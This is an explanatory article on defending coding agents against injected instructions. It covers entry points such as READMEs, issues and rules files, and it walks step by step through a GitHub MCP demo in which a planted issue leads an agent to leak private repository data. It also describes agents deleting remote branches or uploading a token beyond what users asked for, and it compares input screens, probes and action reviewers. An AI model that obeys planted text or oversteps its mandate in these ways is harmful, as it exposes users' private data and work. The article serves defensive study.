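# Monitoring coding agents for injected instructions, and matching the scrutiny to the risk of the task

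## How injected instructions reach a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model (a program that continues a given text) that works on software by calling tools in a loop. It reads and edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages until it finishes the job a person gave it. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub Copilot are widely used examples. The agent reads a lot of text that neither its user nor its operator (the company or team that set it up) wrote. Strangers file bug reports, publish packages and run websites, and any of them can plant an injected instruction, which is an instruction for the agent to do something its user never requested. Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the user or operator could have written or changed.

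The damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can access. Many coding agents have a terminal, a network connection and the user's own credentials, so a successful injection can lead to deleted work, tampered code or exfiltration (sending private data somewhere the user did not authorise). Defenders therefore monitor the agent. An input screen examines text before the agent acts on it, an action reviewer allows or blocks actions before they run, and people approve some actions by hand and read the records of others.

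### The loop on one small task

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) traces how OpenAI's agent handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README. Before the model receives the request, the Codex program places it at the end of a longer prompt, after OpenAI's general instructions, a description of each available tool, the limits on file and network access, further instructions that Codex gathers from several sources, and the current folder.

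The model's first reply is a tool call, a request to run a command that prints the README. The Codex program runs the command, appends the tool output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model can now read the README and request an edit or another file. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of a tool call.

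Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, so a sentence from a README read at the second step is still there at the fortieth, unless the program has condensed the conversation. An agent can therefore act on a planted instruction long after reading it.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for attacks on programs that paste untrusted text into a model's prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it and never interacts with the system directly.

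Willison took the name from an older weakness in databases. If a program builds a database command by inserting a visitor's text directly into it, the visitor can add commands. Database engineers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, but in an April 2023 update he called it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments.

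Labels inside the sequence help somewhat. Codex marks each message in its opening prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), which indicates how much weight the model should give it. But no component of the model enforces the label. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data in any of them. Putting instructions in the system message and data in the user message was not an adequate substitute. Careful prompting and further training also fell short, at least if the model was to stay useful.

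*ASIDE* (2025) addresses the underlying cause, which is that an ordinary model converts a given token into the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. ASIDE rotates the numbers for document text, so that the two kinds of text differ from the start. Models with this change separated instructions from documents better, even without safety training, but not completely. The method also requires altering the model, which a team renting a commercial one cannot do.

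### Where the text comes in

Software work offers an unusual number of places to plant an instruction.

| Entry point | Who could have written it | How the agent comes to read it |
|---|---|---|
| README and setup guides | Maintainers, or anyone whose change they accepted | While installing or building the project |
| Rules files for agents | The same people | The coding tool loads them when a session starts |
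| Code comments, tests, build settings | Contributors, or authors of copied code | While reading, building or testing code |
| Issues and pull requests | On a public project, anyone with an account | While sorting reports, reviewing changes or fixing bugs |
| Package documentation | The package's publisher | While looking up how to use a dependency |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | They enter the prompt before the user's request |
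| Web pages | Anyone | During a search or a fetch |
| Logs and command output | Anyone whose input a program records | While looking for the cause of a fault |

On GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed in public, an issue is a bug report or request posted on a project's page, and a pull request is a proposed change to the project's files. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that issues and READMEs expose different people. The likely victim of a README is a visitor, whose agent reads what the maintainers wrote. Issues expose the maintainers, because their own agents read what strangers wrote, often with permission to change the project.

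Some of this text never appears on a person's screen. When GitHub displays an issue, it hides notes written as HTML comments, but most agents receive the raw text, which includes them. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text and checked the candidates by hand. They found 2,281 hidden passages addressed to AI systems, of which 43 were attacks, about one attack per 3.3 million items searched. The attacks were rare but deliberate, since more than half addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, they reported that one, a small and fast model, complied in 19% of cases.

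Their count leaves out instructions written in plain view, so it is a minimum for the number of attacks on the site. Hiding text also proves little about its author's intent. Two thirds of the 2,281 passages came from projects coordinating their own agents. Others set the language of an AI reviewer, or asked agents to leave part of a form for a human to fill in.

Hostile code in tests and build settings is a related danger, because it can do harm without influencing the model. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, put data-stealing code into copies of 20 real projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks in them. With the same hostile files in place, the theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests and in 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. They attribute the gap to the agent reading code more selectively and running less of it when it fixes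 a bug.

### Why a repository is a hard place to find them

A sentence telling the reader to run a command stands out in an email or a news article, but it is normal in a repository (a project's folder of files and their history). Setup guides list commands to run, and rules files are written to give agents orders. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 rules files and found test procedures in 75.9% of them but security requirements in only 14.8%. The files also grew through frequent small additions, so a new line of instruction is routine.

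An agent has to follow some of this to be useful, and attackers can use that to misdirect it. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, planted instructions in real README files and got a commercial agent to send out private files in up to 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people in their user study noticed the planted text, and the automatic detectors they tried could not catch it reliably without an unacceptable number of false alarms. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, never opened the setup script mentioned in a README before running it, even though Opus read the README itself thoroughly, over several screens.

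Part of the difficulty is defining an injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, count a passage in a tool output as an injection if it tries to get the agent to do anything the user did not ask for. By this definition, a note asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a workshop is an instruction but not an injection, and real tool outputs contain many such notes. Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. A maintainer who tells the project's own agent to skip an issue is therefore configuring it, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it, possibly in nearly the same words. Under either definition, the wording alone is not enough, and a monitor also needs information about what the user asked for or who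 wrote the text.

### One incident from start to finish

On 26 May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a demonstration that has become a standard example. In it, a user has several private GitHub repositories and a public one that holds a small Pac-Man game. The user has connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to GitHub through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models outside tools. The researchers set up the account and the repositories themselves, so nobody lost real data.

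1. The attacker posts an issue in the public repository. This requires only a GitHub account.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues there.
3. The agent fetches them, and the planted text enters its context. An input screen could act here, on reading.
4. The agent requests the contents of the private repositories, because the issue asks for information about the author. An action reviewer could stop this call, since the user had asked only about the public project.
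5. The agent requests a new pull request in the public repository, with the private material in it. This is the last point at which a block prevents the leak.
6. The pull request goes up, showing the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. A review of the record could find it afterwards and shorten the exposure, but could not recall copies that others had made.

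The GitHub server worked as its programmers intended, and nothing else in the chain was broken in the usual sense. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server acted through the user's account, which gave the agent access to the private repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison blamed the combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

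Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, careful checking would have avoided the leak, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow". Invariant Labs sells monitoring software, so its broader claims, such as that many off-the-shelf detectors miss this attack, call for some caution. One staged run on a 2025 model shows that the route exists but not how often it works. The attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on live projects are better evidence that people try it.

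### Injection, overstepping and honest mistakes

An agent can do the same damage with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log: an agent deleted remote branches (separate lines of work stored on a server) after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent was working towards the user's goal but went further than the user would have approved.

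An agent can also make an honest mistake about a fact, such as believing a shared resource is a test copy and deleting it. In an injection, by contrast, the goal itself comes from someone else. Anthropic adds a fourth cause, a model pursuing a goal of its own, but wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time.

An action reviewer often doesn't need to know what caused an action. Sending the contents of a credentials file to an unknown address is outside what the user asked for, whether a web page suggested it or the agent thought it would help with debugging, so the reviewer can block it in either case. An input screen can't catch an agent's own overstepping or mistakes, because there is no planted text to find. The cause does matter after the block. An instruction planted in an issue, for example, is still there for the next agent to read, whereas an overeager agent may only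 need a clearer request.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 tool outputs, and 100 of them carry an injected instruction. The figures are invented for the example.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the monitor catches, which here is 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate, which Anthropic and others call the false-negative rate, is the share it lets through, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, which here is 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The same three measures apply to an action reviewer, which looks for dangerous actions instead of injected text.

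At a false-positive rate of 1%, more than half of the 189 alarms in the table are false. That share grows as attacks become rarer. At the rate Nakibly and Babo found for hidden attacks on GitHub, the same monitor would raise about 33,000 false alarms for every real attack it checked. Manual review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items their own classifier had labelled as attacks. Long sessions also make false alarms more likely. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an agent that makes 200 harmless tool calls has an 87% chance of setting off at least one.

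Recall is harder to measure outside a laboratory, because it requires counting the attacks that nobody noticed. Nakibly and Babo's reviewers found 11 further attacks that the classifier had mislabeled, but only because an earlier filter had passed those items to a human reader.

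## Screening what the agent reads

An input screen sits between a tool and the agent. It scores each text the tool returns or gives a verdict on it, and the program that runs the agent decides what to do with flagged text. The simplest screens examine only the text. Others also use the user's request or the numbers inside the agent's model, or they run a model on the text and observe what the model does.

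### One million tool outputs

Injections are rare, which affects the design of every screen. As an illustration, suppose a company's agents read one million tool outputs, 100 of which carry an injected instruction, and a screen catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Attacks caught: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Attacks missed: 5
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Real attacks as a share of all alarms: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.9%

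Whoever handles the alarms has to check about 106 to find one attack. Better recall would hardly help, because only five attacks go undetected. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless outputs.

The usual remedy is a slower second check that examines only the outputs the screen has flagged. Kale and Vishwanath assume that a language model needs about one second to check an item. At that speed, checking all one million outputs would take 278 hours, while checking the 10,094 flagged ones would take less than three. If the second check also has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, about 90 attacks and 100 false alarms would remain, few enough for a person to read.

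That sum assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both react to the same wording. By the same sum, recall falls from 95% to about 90%, because each attack now has two chances to slip through. The first screen therefore needs to catch nearly everything while using little compute. It can raise more false alarms than would be tolerable if each one interrupted the user. Some action reviewers work in two stages for the same reason.

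### Small text classifiers

The easiest screens to adopt are small language models trained only to classify text, using examples labelled as injections or as harmless. The classifier takes in the tool output, in pieces if it is long, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The program flags the text if the score passes a threshold, usually 0.5. A team can add a classifier to any agent, because the classifier needs no access to the agent's model. But an ordinary classifier has no information about what the user asked for or who wrote the text.

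*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of these classifiers, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Developers usually report scores on collections of prompts and documents, but a classifier that screens what an agent reads mostly receives records, lists and confirmations. Liu therefore built a test from two agent benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a Slack account and a travel site, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

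Both benchmarks come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a model and recorded the results, which had to be harmless because the data contained no attacks yet. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and coding answers with and without injections.

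The table gives the results for five of the classifiers. The two columns on false alarms use each classifier's default threshold, and the three columns on attacks use a threshold at which the classifier flags 1% of harmless items.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
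| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a bank's confirmation that read "Password updated." A team that had picked PIGuard for its BIPIA result would have had false alarms in most tasks. With the threshold set to keep false alarms tolerable, it would have caught almost none of the injections in AgentDojo.

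Liu used Kendall's τ to measure how well the ranking of classifiers on one benchmark predicts their ranking on another. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a τ of about 0 means they are unrelated. For rankings by attacks caught, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For rankings by false alarms, τ was 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. So a team can weed out classifiers that raise too many false alarms by running them on its own agent's ordinary, attack-free tool outputs, but it can't infer from a published score how many attacks a classifier will catch.

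The training data explains much of this, and the form of the examples mattered more than the particular attacks in them. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught those 53 no more often than the ones missing from its training data (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs was trained on agent-style inputs. Its training data did not overlap with any of the benchmarks, yet it led on both agent benchmarks.

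This is a concern when screening a repository, because harmless text there is full of commands. Two further detectors flagged every harmless README passage that Liu gave them, and Liu left them out of the comparison. Results on other prose don't show how a detector will perform on a repository either, since the share it flags can vary widely with the type of text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of τ-bench's tool outputs.

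Liu's detection rates are also higher than a team should expect in practice. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and an attacker who targets a particular detector would evade it more often. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless items used in the test, which a team cannot do in advance. Neither agent benchmark contains coding work, so the ranking may change again on build logs and source files.

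### A second model as judge

A judge is a general language model that receives the user's request and the tool output, and is told to check the output for any attempt to steer the assistant beyond that request. The request gives the judge some of the context that a plain classifier lacks. Liu's version scores the output by comparing the probabilities that the judge's answer begins with "yes" or "no".

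In Liu's tests, the extra information did not make up for the lack of specialised training. At a 1% false-positive rate, two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) caught 54–78% of the attacks in the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best small classifiers. On BIPIA they caught 14.9% and 8.3%. Both judges are small, older models, and Liu did not test a current large one, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best available judge would perform.

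The question in its prompt also limits what a judge can catch. Liu's wording worked better on attacks that request a new action than on some other kinds, and every approach in the study missed whole classes of injection that were unlike its training examples. A judge also has to read the untrusted text, so injected instructions can mislead it just as they can mislead the agent. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) notes that attackers can get past detectors that rely on prompting. These weaknesses and the extra second per item make a judge better suited to the second check than to the first.

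### Probes on the agent's hidden states

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. For an injection probe, h usually comes from the last token before the agent's reply begins, when the model has processed the tool output but has not yet acted. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed h. Only the model's developer or a team that hosts an open model itself can use a probe, because it requires access to the model's internals.

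Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless items score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

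AUROC is useful for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold, but a detector with a high AUROC can still be useless for screening. A detector that scores every attack above 98% of harmless outputs and below the remaining 2% has an AUROC of 0.98. Yet at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless outputs, it catches no attacks, and to catch any it has to raise 20,000 false alarms per million harmless outputs. AUROC also depends on which harmless items the researchers chose.

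Kale and Vishwanath study that choice. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) had trained linear probes on multi-step agents that reached an AUROC of 0.93–0.98 on held-out data. Kale and Vishwanath applied the same method to six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters: two Qwen models, two Nemotron models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model.

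In the standard evaluation, the positive examples are moments just after the agent has read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the same attacked runs. But AgentDojo places its injections at predictable points, and an injection usually makes the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath therefore built a classifier that uses only seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs. It reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 without access to the text or the hidden states, close to the 0.97–1.00 of the real probes. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80–0.86.

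A fairer comparison needs harmless cases that match the attacks in position and appearance. Kale and Vishwanath paired each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. They also made a look-alike that keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice, such as news that a meeting has moved to Friday. In another version, they replaced the injection with a plain instruction to a human reader. They also tested the attacker's request as plain text to check that a probe was not relying on the formatting.

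The seven-number classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.65–0.75 against clean twins, which contained no injection. The standard probe kept a median AUROC of 0.87 in applications it had trained on, so it had learned something about injections. But at the default threshold, it flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins.

### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath then added the clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, or matched negatives. They also added the other moments of the clean runs, and the plain-text attacks as positive examples. With these additions, neither position nor formatting could separate the attacks from the harmless examples. Because they also changed the training procedure, they tested the new procedure on the old data to separate its effect from that of the new data. The table shows the median share flagged across the six models at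 the default threshold.

| Setting and test case | Standard probe | New procedure, standard data | New procedure, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen applications: clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Seen: harmless look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Seen: harmless instructions | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Seen: plain-text attacks | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| New applications: clean twins | 70% | 39% | 6% |
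| New: harmless look-alikes | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| New: harmless instructions | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| New: plain-text attacks | 95% | 89% | 58% |

In applications the probe had trained on, the new data removed most of the false alarms, and the probe missed almost no additional attacks. The AUROC against clean twins rose from 0.87 to 0.98. When Kale and Vishwanath added each kind of data separately, clean twins mainly stopped the probe from reacting to position, and look-alikes mainly stopped it from reacting to formatting. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding twins.

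The improved probe's advantage shrinks if the team sets a sensible threshold. If one tool output in a hundred carries an attack, then at a threshold of 0.5 the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, which would take 88 hours. The improved probe would send 74,000, which would take 21 hours. With a threshold that flags 1% of the training applications' normal outputs, each probe sends about 20,000. The improved probe then catches 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe catches 79%. Most of this difference comes from the new procedure, which reaches 91% on the old data.

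The probe misses more attacks in applications it wasn't trained on. When Kale and Vishwanath trained it on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested it on the other two, false alarms stayed low, but it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. The result also varied by model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the improved probe caught 82% of attacks on Gemma-4 (versus 30% for the standard probe) and 31% on Qwen3.5 (versus 23%). On the two Nemotron models, it caught slightly fewer than the standard probe.

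The results also depended on how the threshold was set. With the threshold from the training applications, the improved probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications, about the same as the standard probe's 80%. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on the new application's own normal outputs, the standard probe caught 87% and the improved probe 74%. Such a strict threshold is already above the scores of most clean twins, so there is less of a shortcut left to remove. The attacks that the improved probe missed were often harmless in practice, since on four of the six models the agent had fallen for far fewer of them than of the attacks the probe caught.

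A probe may not be necessary. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. With matched negatives, it flagged only 4% of look-alikes in the seen applications, and it separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did. In new applications, it caught 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on the new traffic, but only 38% with one carried over. A team that can sample its own traffic therefore has less reason to use a probe. The probe still did better on plain-text attacks, which resemble ordinary prose.

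These results all come from one benchmark, AgentDojo, which has no coding tasks. AgentDojo also reuses the same attacker account within an application, so in seen applications the probe may detect some attacks from a familiar bank account number or email address. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. Their closest approximation to a repository is a projection for traffic rich in instructions. They project that if a quarter of normal outputs contained a harmless instruction, the improved probe would send 47,000 outputs per million to the second check instead of 21,000.

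Liu's classifiers and these probes fail in much the same way. Both learn whatever distinguishes the examples in their training data, so they score well on tests built from similar examples. A coding team that trains its own screen could easily get matched negatives by running its usual tasks with and without the injection, and by including many genuine setup guides and rules files.

### Testing whether the text triggers an action

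Some screens run a model on the suspect text and observe what the model does. CheckTool, from Yu and colleagues, gives the tool output to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool, which ordinary data such as a list of appointments should not cause. If the model makes no call, the text passes to the agent. Otherwise, the program can reject the output and return an error, or it can give the text back to the model, name the tool that the text triggered, and ask for a version without the words that triggered the call.

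Yu and colleagues tested CheckTool on AgentDojo with three open models. Without a defence, their strongest attack succeeded in 22–30% of runs, and CheckTool reduced this to 2.1–2.4%. But CheckTool also lowered the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, from 62% to 54% for gpt-oss-120b, from 49% to 33% for Llama-3.1-70b, and from 84% to 42% for Qwen3-32b. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted something the task needed.

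CheckTool also needs at least one extra model call for each output, and it misses attacks that alter the details of an action the agent was already going to take. It is probably a poor fit for coding, although Yu and colleagues did not test it there. A README that explains how to install a package could well trigger a tool call, and the agent often needs that passage.

### Removing a rules file's permissions one at a time

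Rules files are the hardest case for any screen that looks for instructions, because they consist of instructions. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a rules file requires more access than the task needs. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to rename a function, but the project's rules file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server before finishing.

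1. A language model translates the rules file into separate permissions. The upload needs three: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server.
2. Aletheia builds a sandbox, a set of limits on files, programs and network access that the operating system enforces whatever the agent decides. This first sandbox grants all three permissions, together with the basic access that renaming a function requires.
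3. It builds three more sandboxes, each of which lacks one of the permissions.
4. An agent performs the same task with the same rules file in all four sandboxes, starting from a fresh copy of the project each time.
5. The same tests check every result. Whoever sets up the check has to write them independently of the rules file, since otherwise the file could define the upload as part of the job.

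Aletheia calls a permission p unnecessary if three conditions hold:

Pass(all permissions) and Pass(without p) and Access(without p) ⊊ Access(all permissions)

The last condition is that removing p must take away some access. For example, if the file also includes permission to read the whole folder, deleting the permission to read one archive inside it changes nothing, so a successful run wouldn't show that the archive permission is unnecessary. Aletheia flags the rules file if it finds at least one unnecessary permission. Checking a file with n permissions takes n + 1 runs.

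Shi and colleagues tried this on 314 rules files with injected instructions and 85 harmless ones, 80 of them from real projects. Aletheia flagged all 314 attacks and three of the harmless files, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. On the harmless files, a test took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. At that rate, testing a million tool outputs would take well over a year of computing time and cost $220,000. But a rules file changes far less often than an agent reads a web page, so a team could run the test each time the file changes.

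The perfect score is limited evidence because every test used the same small renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5, and all the attacks came from a single collection. With only 85 harmless files, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%. Renaming a function needs very little access, so almost anything an attacker wants goes beyond what the task needs. A legitimate rule about publishing a release would too, which is why Shi and colleagues recommend testing rules against the tasks they are meant for. They treat a flag as evidence of excess access, not malice. The method offers little protection against a rule that misuses access the task does need.

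### What to do with a flagged output

The number of false alarms a team can tolerate depends largely on the response to a flag. Stopping the task is the safest response because the agent never acts on the flagged text, but every false alarm then interrupts the user or ends their task. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a long session is likely to produce at least one false alarm.

Withholding the output lets the agent continue with an error message in place of the text. The agent can still complete the task if the information is available elsewhere, but not if the output was the report of the bug that the user wanted fixed. Yu and colleagues ran ProtectAI v2 this way on live agents, and the results support Liu's warning about its false alarms. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell from 62% to 39% with gpt-oss-120b, from 49% to 34% with Llama-3.1-70b, and from 84% to 37% with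 Qwen3-32b. The strongest attack still succeeded in 4–6% of runs.

Removing only the suspicious passage preserves the rest, but may delete something useful without the agent noticing. Yu and colleagues also tried the reverse approach, which they call ParseData. Before a tool call, the model states what data it expects and in what format, then receives only the data that fits. Averaged over the attacks, injections succeeded more often with ParseData than with CheckTool on two of the three models, but agents completed more tasks on all three. ParseData suits tasks where the agent needs an email address or a date, but it offers little protection when the agent needs a whole document, as it does when reading source code.

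Claude Code's auto mode, in which the agent works without asking for approval at each step, has the mildest response to a suspected injection. Anthropic runs a probe on file contents, web pages, command output and the results of external tools. If the probe flags something, the agent still receives all of it, along with a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm therefore loses no information, but a real injection also arrives intact, and the agent may follow it despite the warning. Anthropic relies on a separate action reviewer to block any harmful actions that result, and does not report how often the warning alone is enough.

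The two-stage arrangement allows a graded response. If the first screen flags something, the program can issue a warning while the second check runs, then withhold the output if the second check agrees. If the agent is about to do something irreversible, waiting for the second check makes more sense than warning and carrying on.

### Figures for screens in use

Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, according to a September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) cited by Kale and Vishwanath. Anthropic's account of auto mode gives error rates for the action reviewer but not the probe's recall or false-positive rate.

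The figures Anthropic has released measure how often attacks succeed against a complete agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat reports older results for Claude Opus 4.6. When that model operated a graphical interface, the chance of at least one successful attack in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, it resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. These figures combine the model's own resistance with the effect of any safeguards, so they don't show what share of injections the screen flagged or how many harmless outputs it also flagged.

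## Checking each action before it runs

An injected instruction that gets past the input screen does no harm until the agent acts on it, and an action reviewer can still block that action. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex Auto-review both use a language model as the reviewer. It replaces manual approval by users, who approve almost every time. The two products differ in which actions they review and how much the reviewer can read.

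### One command in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Since version 2.1.283, new terminal sessions start in it unless someone has chosen another mode.

One of the incidents in Anthropic's internal log makes a good test case. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern and requested a command to delete them. In the current version, that command would go through these steps:

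1. Claude Code compares the command with the rules that the user or company has set. A deny rule blocks it and an ask rule brings up a prompt, whatever the reviewing model would have decided. A narrow allow rule lets it run at once. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because almost anything could skip review under them.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code checks whether the action only reads something or edits a file in the working folder. Most such actions run without review. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so the command goes to the classifier, a separate language model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default).
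3. The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's earlier tool calls, the project's rules file and the pending command. It does not receive the list of branches, because that is a tool output.
4. The classifier first gives a one-token answer, yes or no to blocking, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the command runs.
5. If the answer is yes, the classifier receives the same material again, with an instruction to reason before deciding. It compares the command with its block rules, then with the exceptions to those rules, and then with what the user authorised.
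6. If the classifier still decides to block, the command does not run, and the agent receives a refusal with a reason.

Anthropic expects this action to be blocked because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

The two stages differ only in the final instruction, so the server can reuse most of the computation from stage one. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems, reports on running version 2.1.288 in October and describes the same two stages.

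The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it does, regardless of how it looks. If the agent runs a script it wrote, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. By default, it treats only the working folder and the remote repositories connected to that folder when the session started as trusted. Anthropic explains that a company therefore has to list its other repositories, storage and domains in the settings, or the classifier will block routine internal work. Each review also delays the command by one exchange with a model.

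### The same command in Codex

When a Codex agent asks to do something its sandbox doesn't allow, auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. This reviewer examines only such requests, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In Codex's default mode, the agent can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands there, but it has no network access. Deleting branches on a server requires the network, so the agent has to ask to run that command outside the sandbox.

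According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the second agent receives a shortened transcript and the exact request. Here, the transcript would probably include the list of branches. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, such as whether each branch has already been merged, but rarely does. It considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage, then approves or denies the request and gives a reason. The sandbox's limits stay the same for everything else the coding agent does.

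In April 2026 the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, with reasoning set to low. Usage reports have since listed it as "codex-auto-review", and a user on OpenAI's forum asks which model that is in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes an August release that lets users turn on Auto-review with a single command-line option. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer shortly before. OpenAI's published error rates date from April, so they may not apply to the current version.

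### How much the reviewer should read

| Material | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's earlier tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | The relevant ones |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool outputs | No | The relevant ones |
| Facts about the project | Rules file, uncommitted changes, whether a push goes to a public repository | Whatever the reviewer's own checks turn up |

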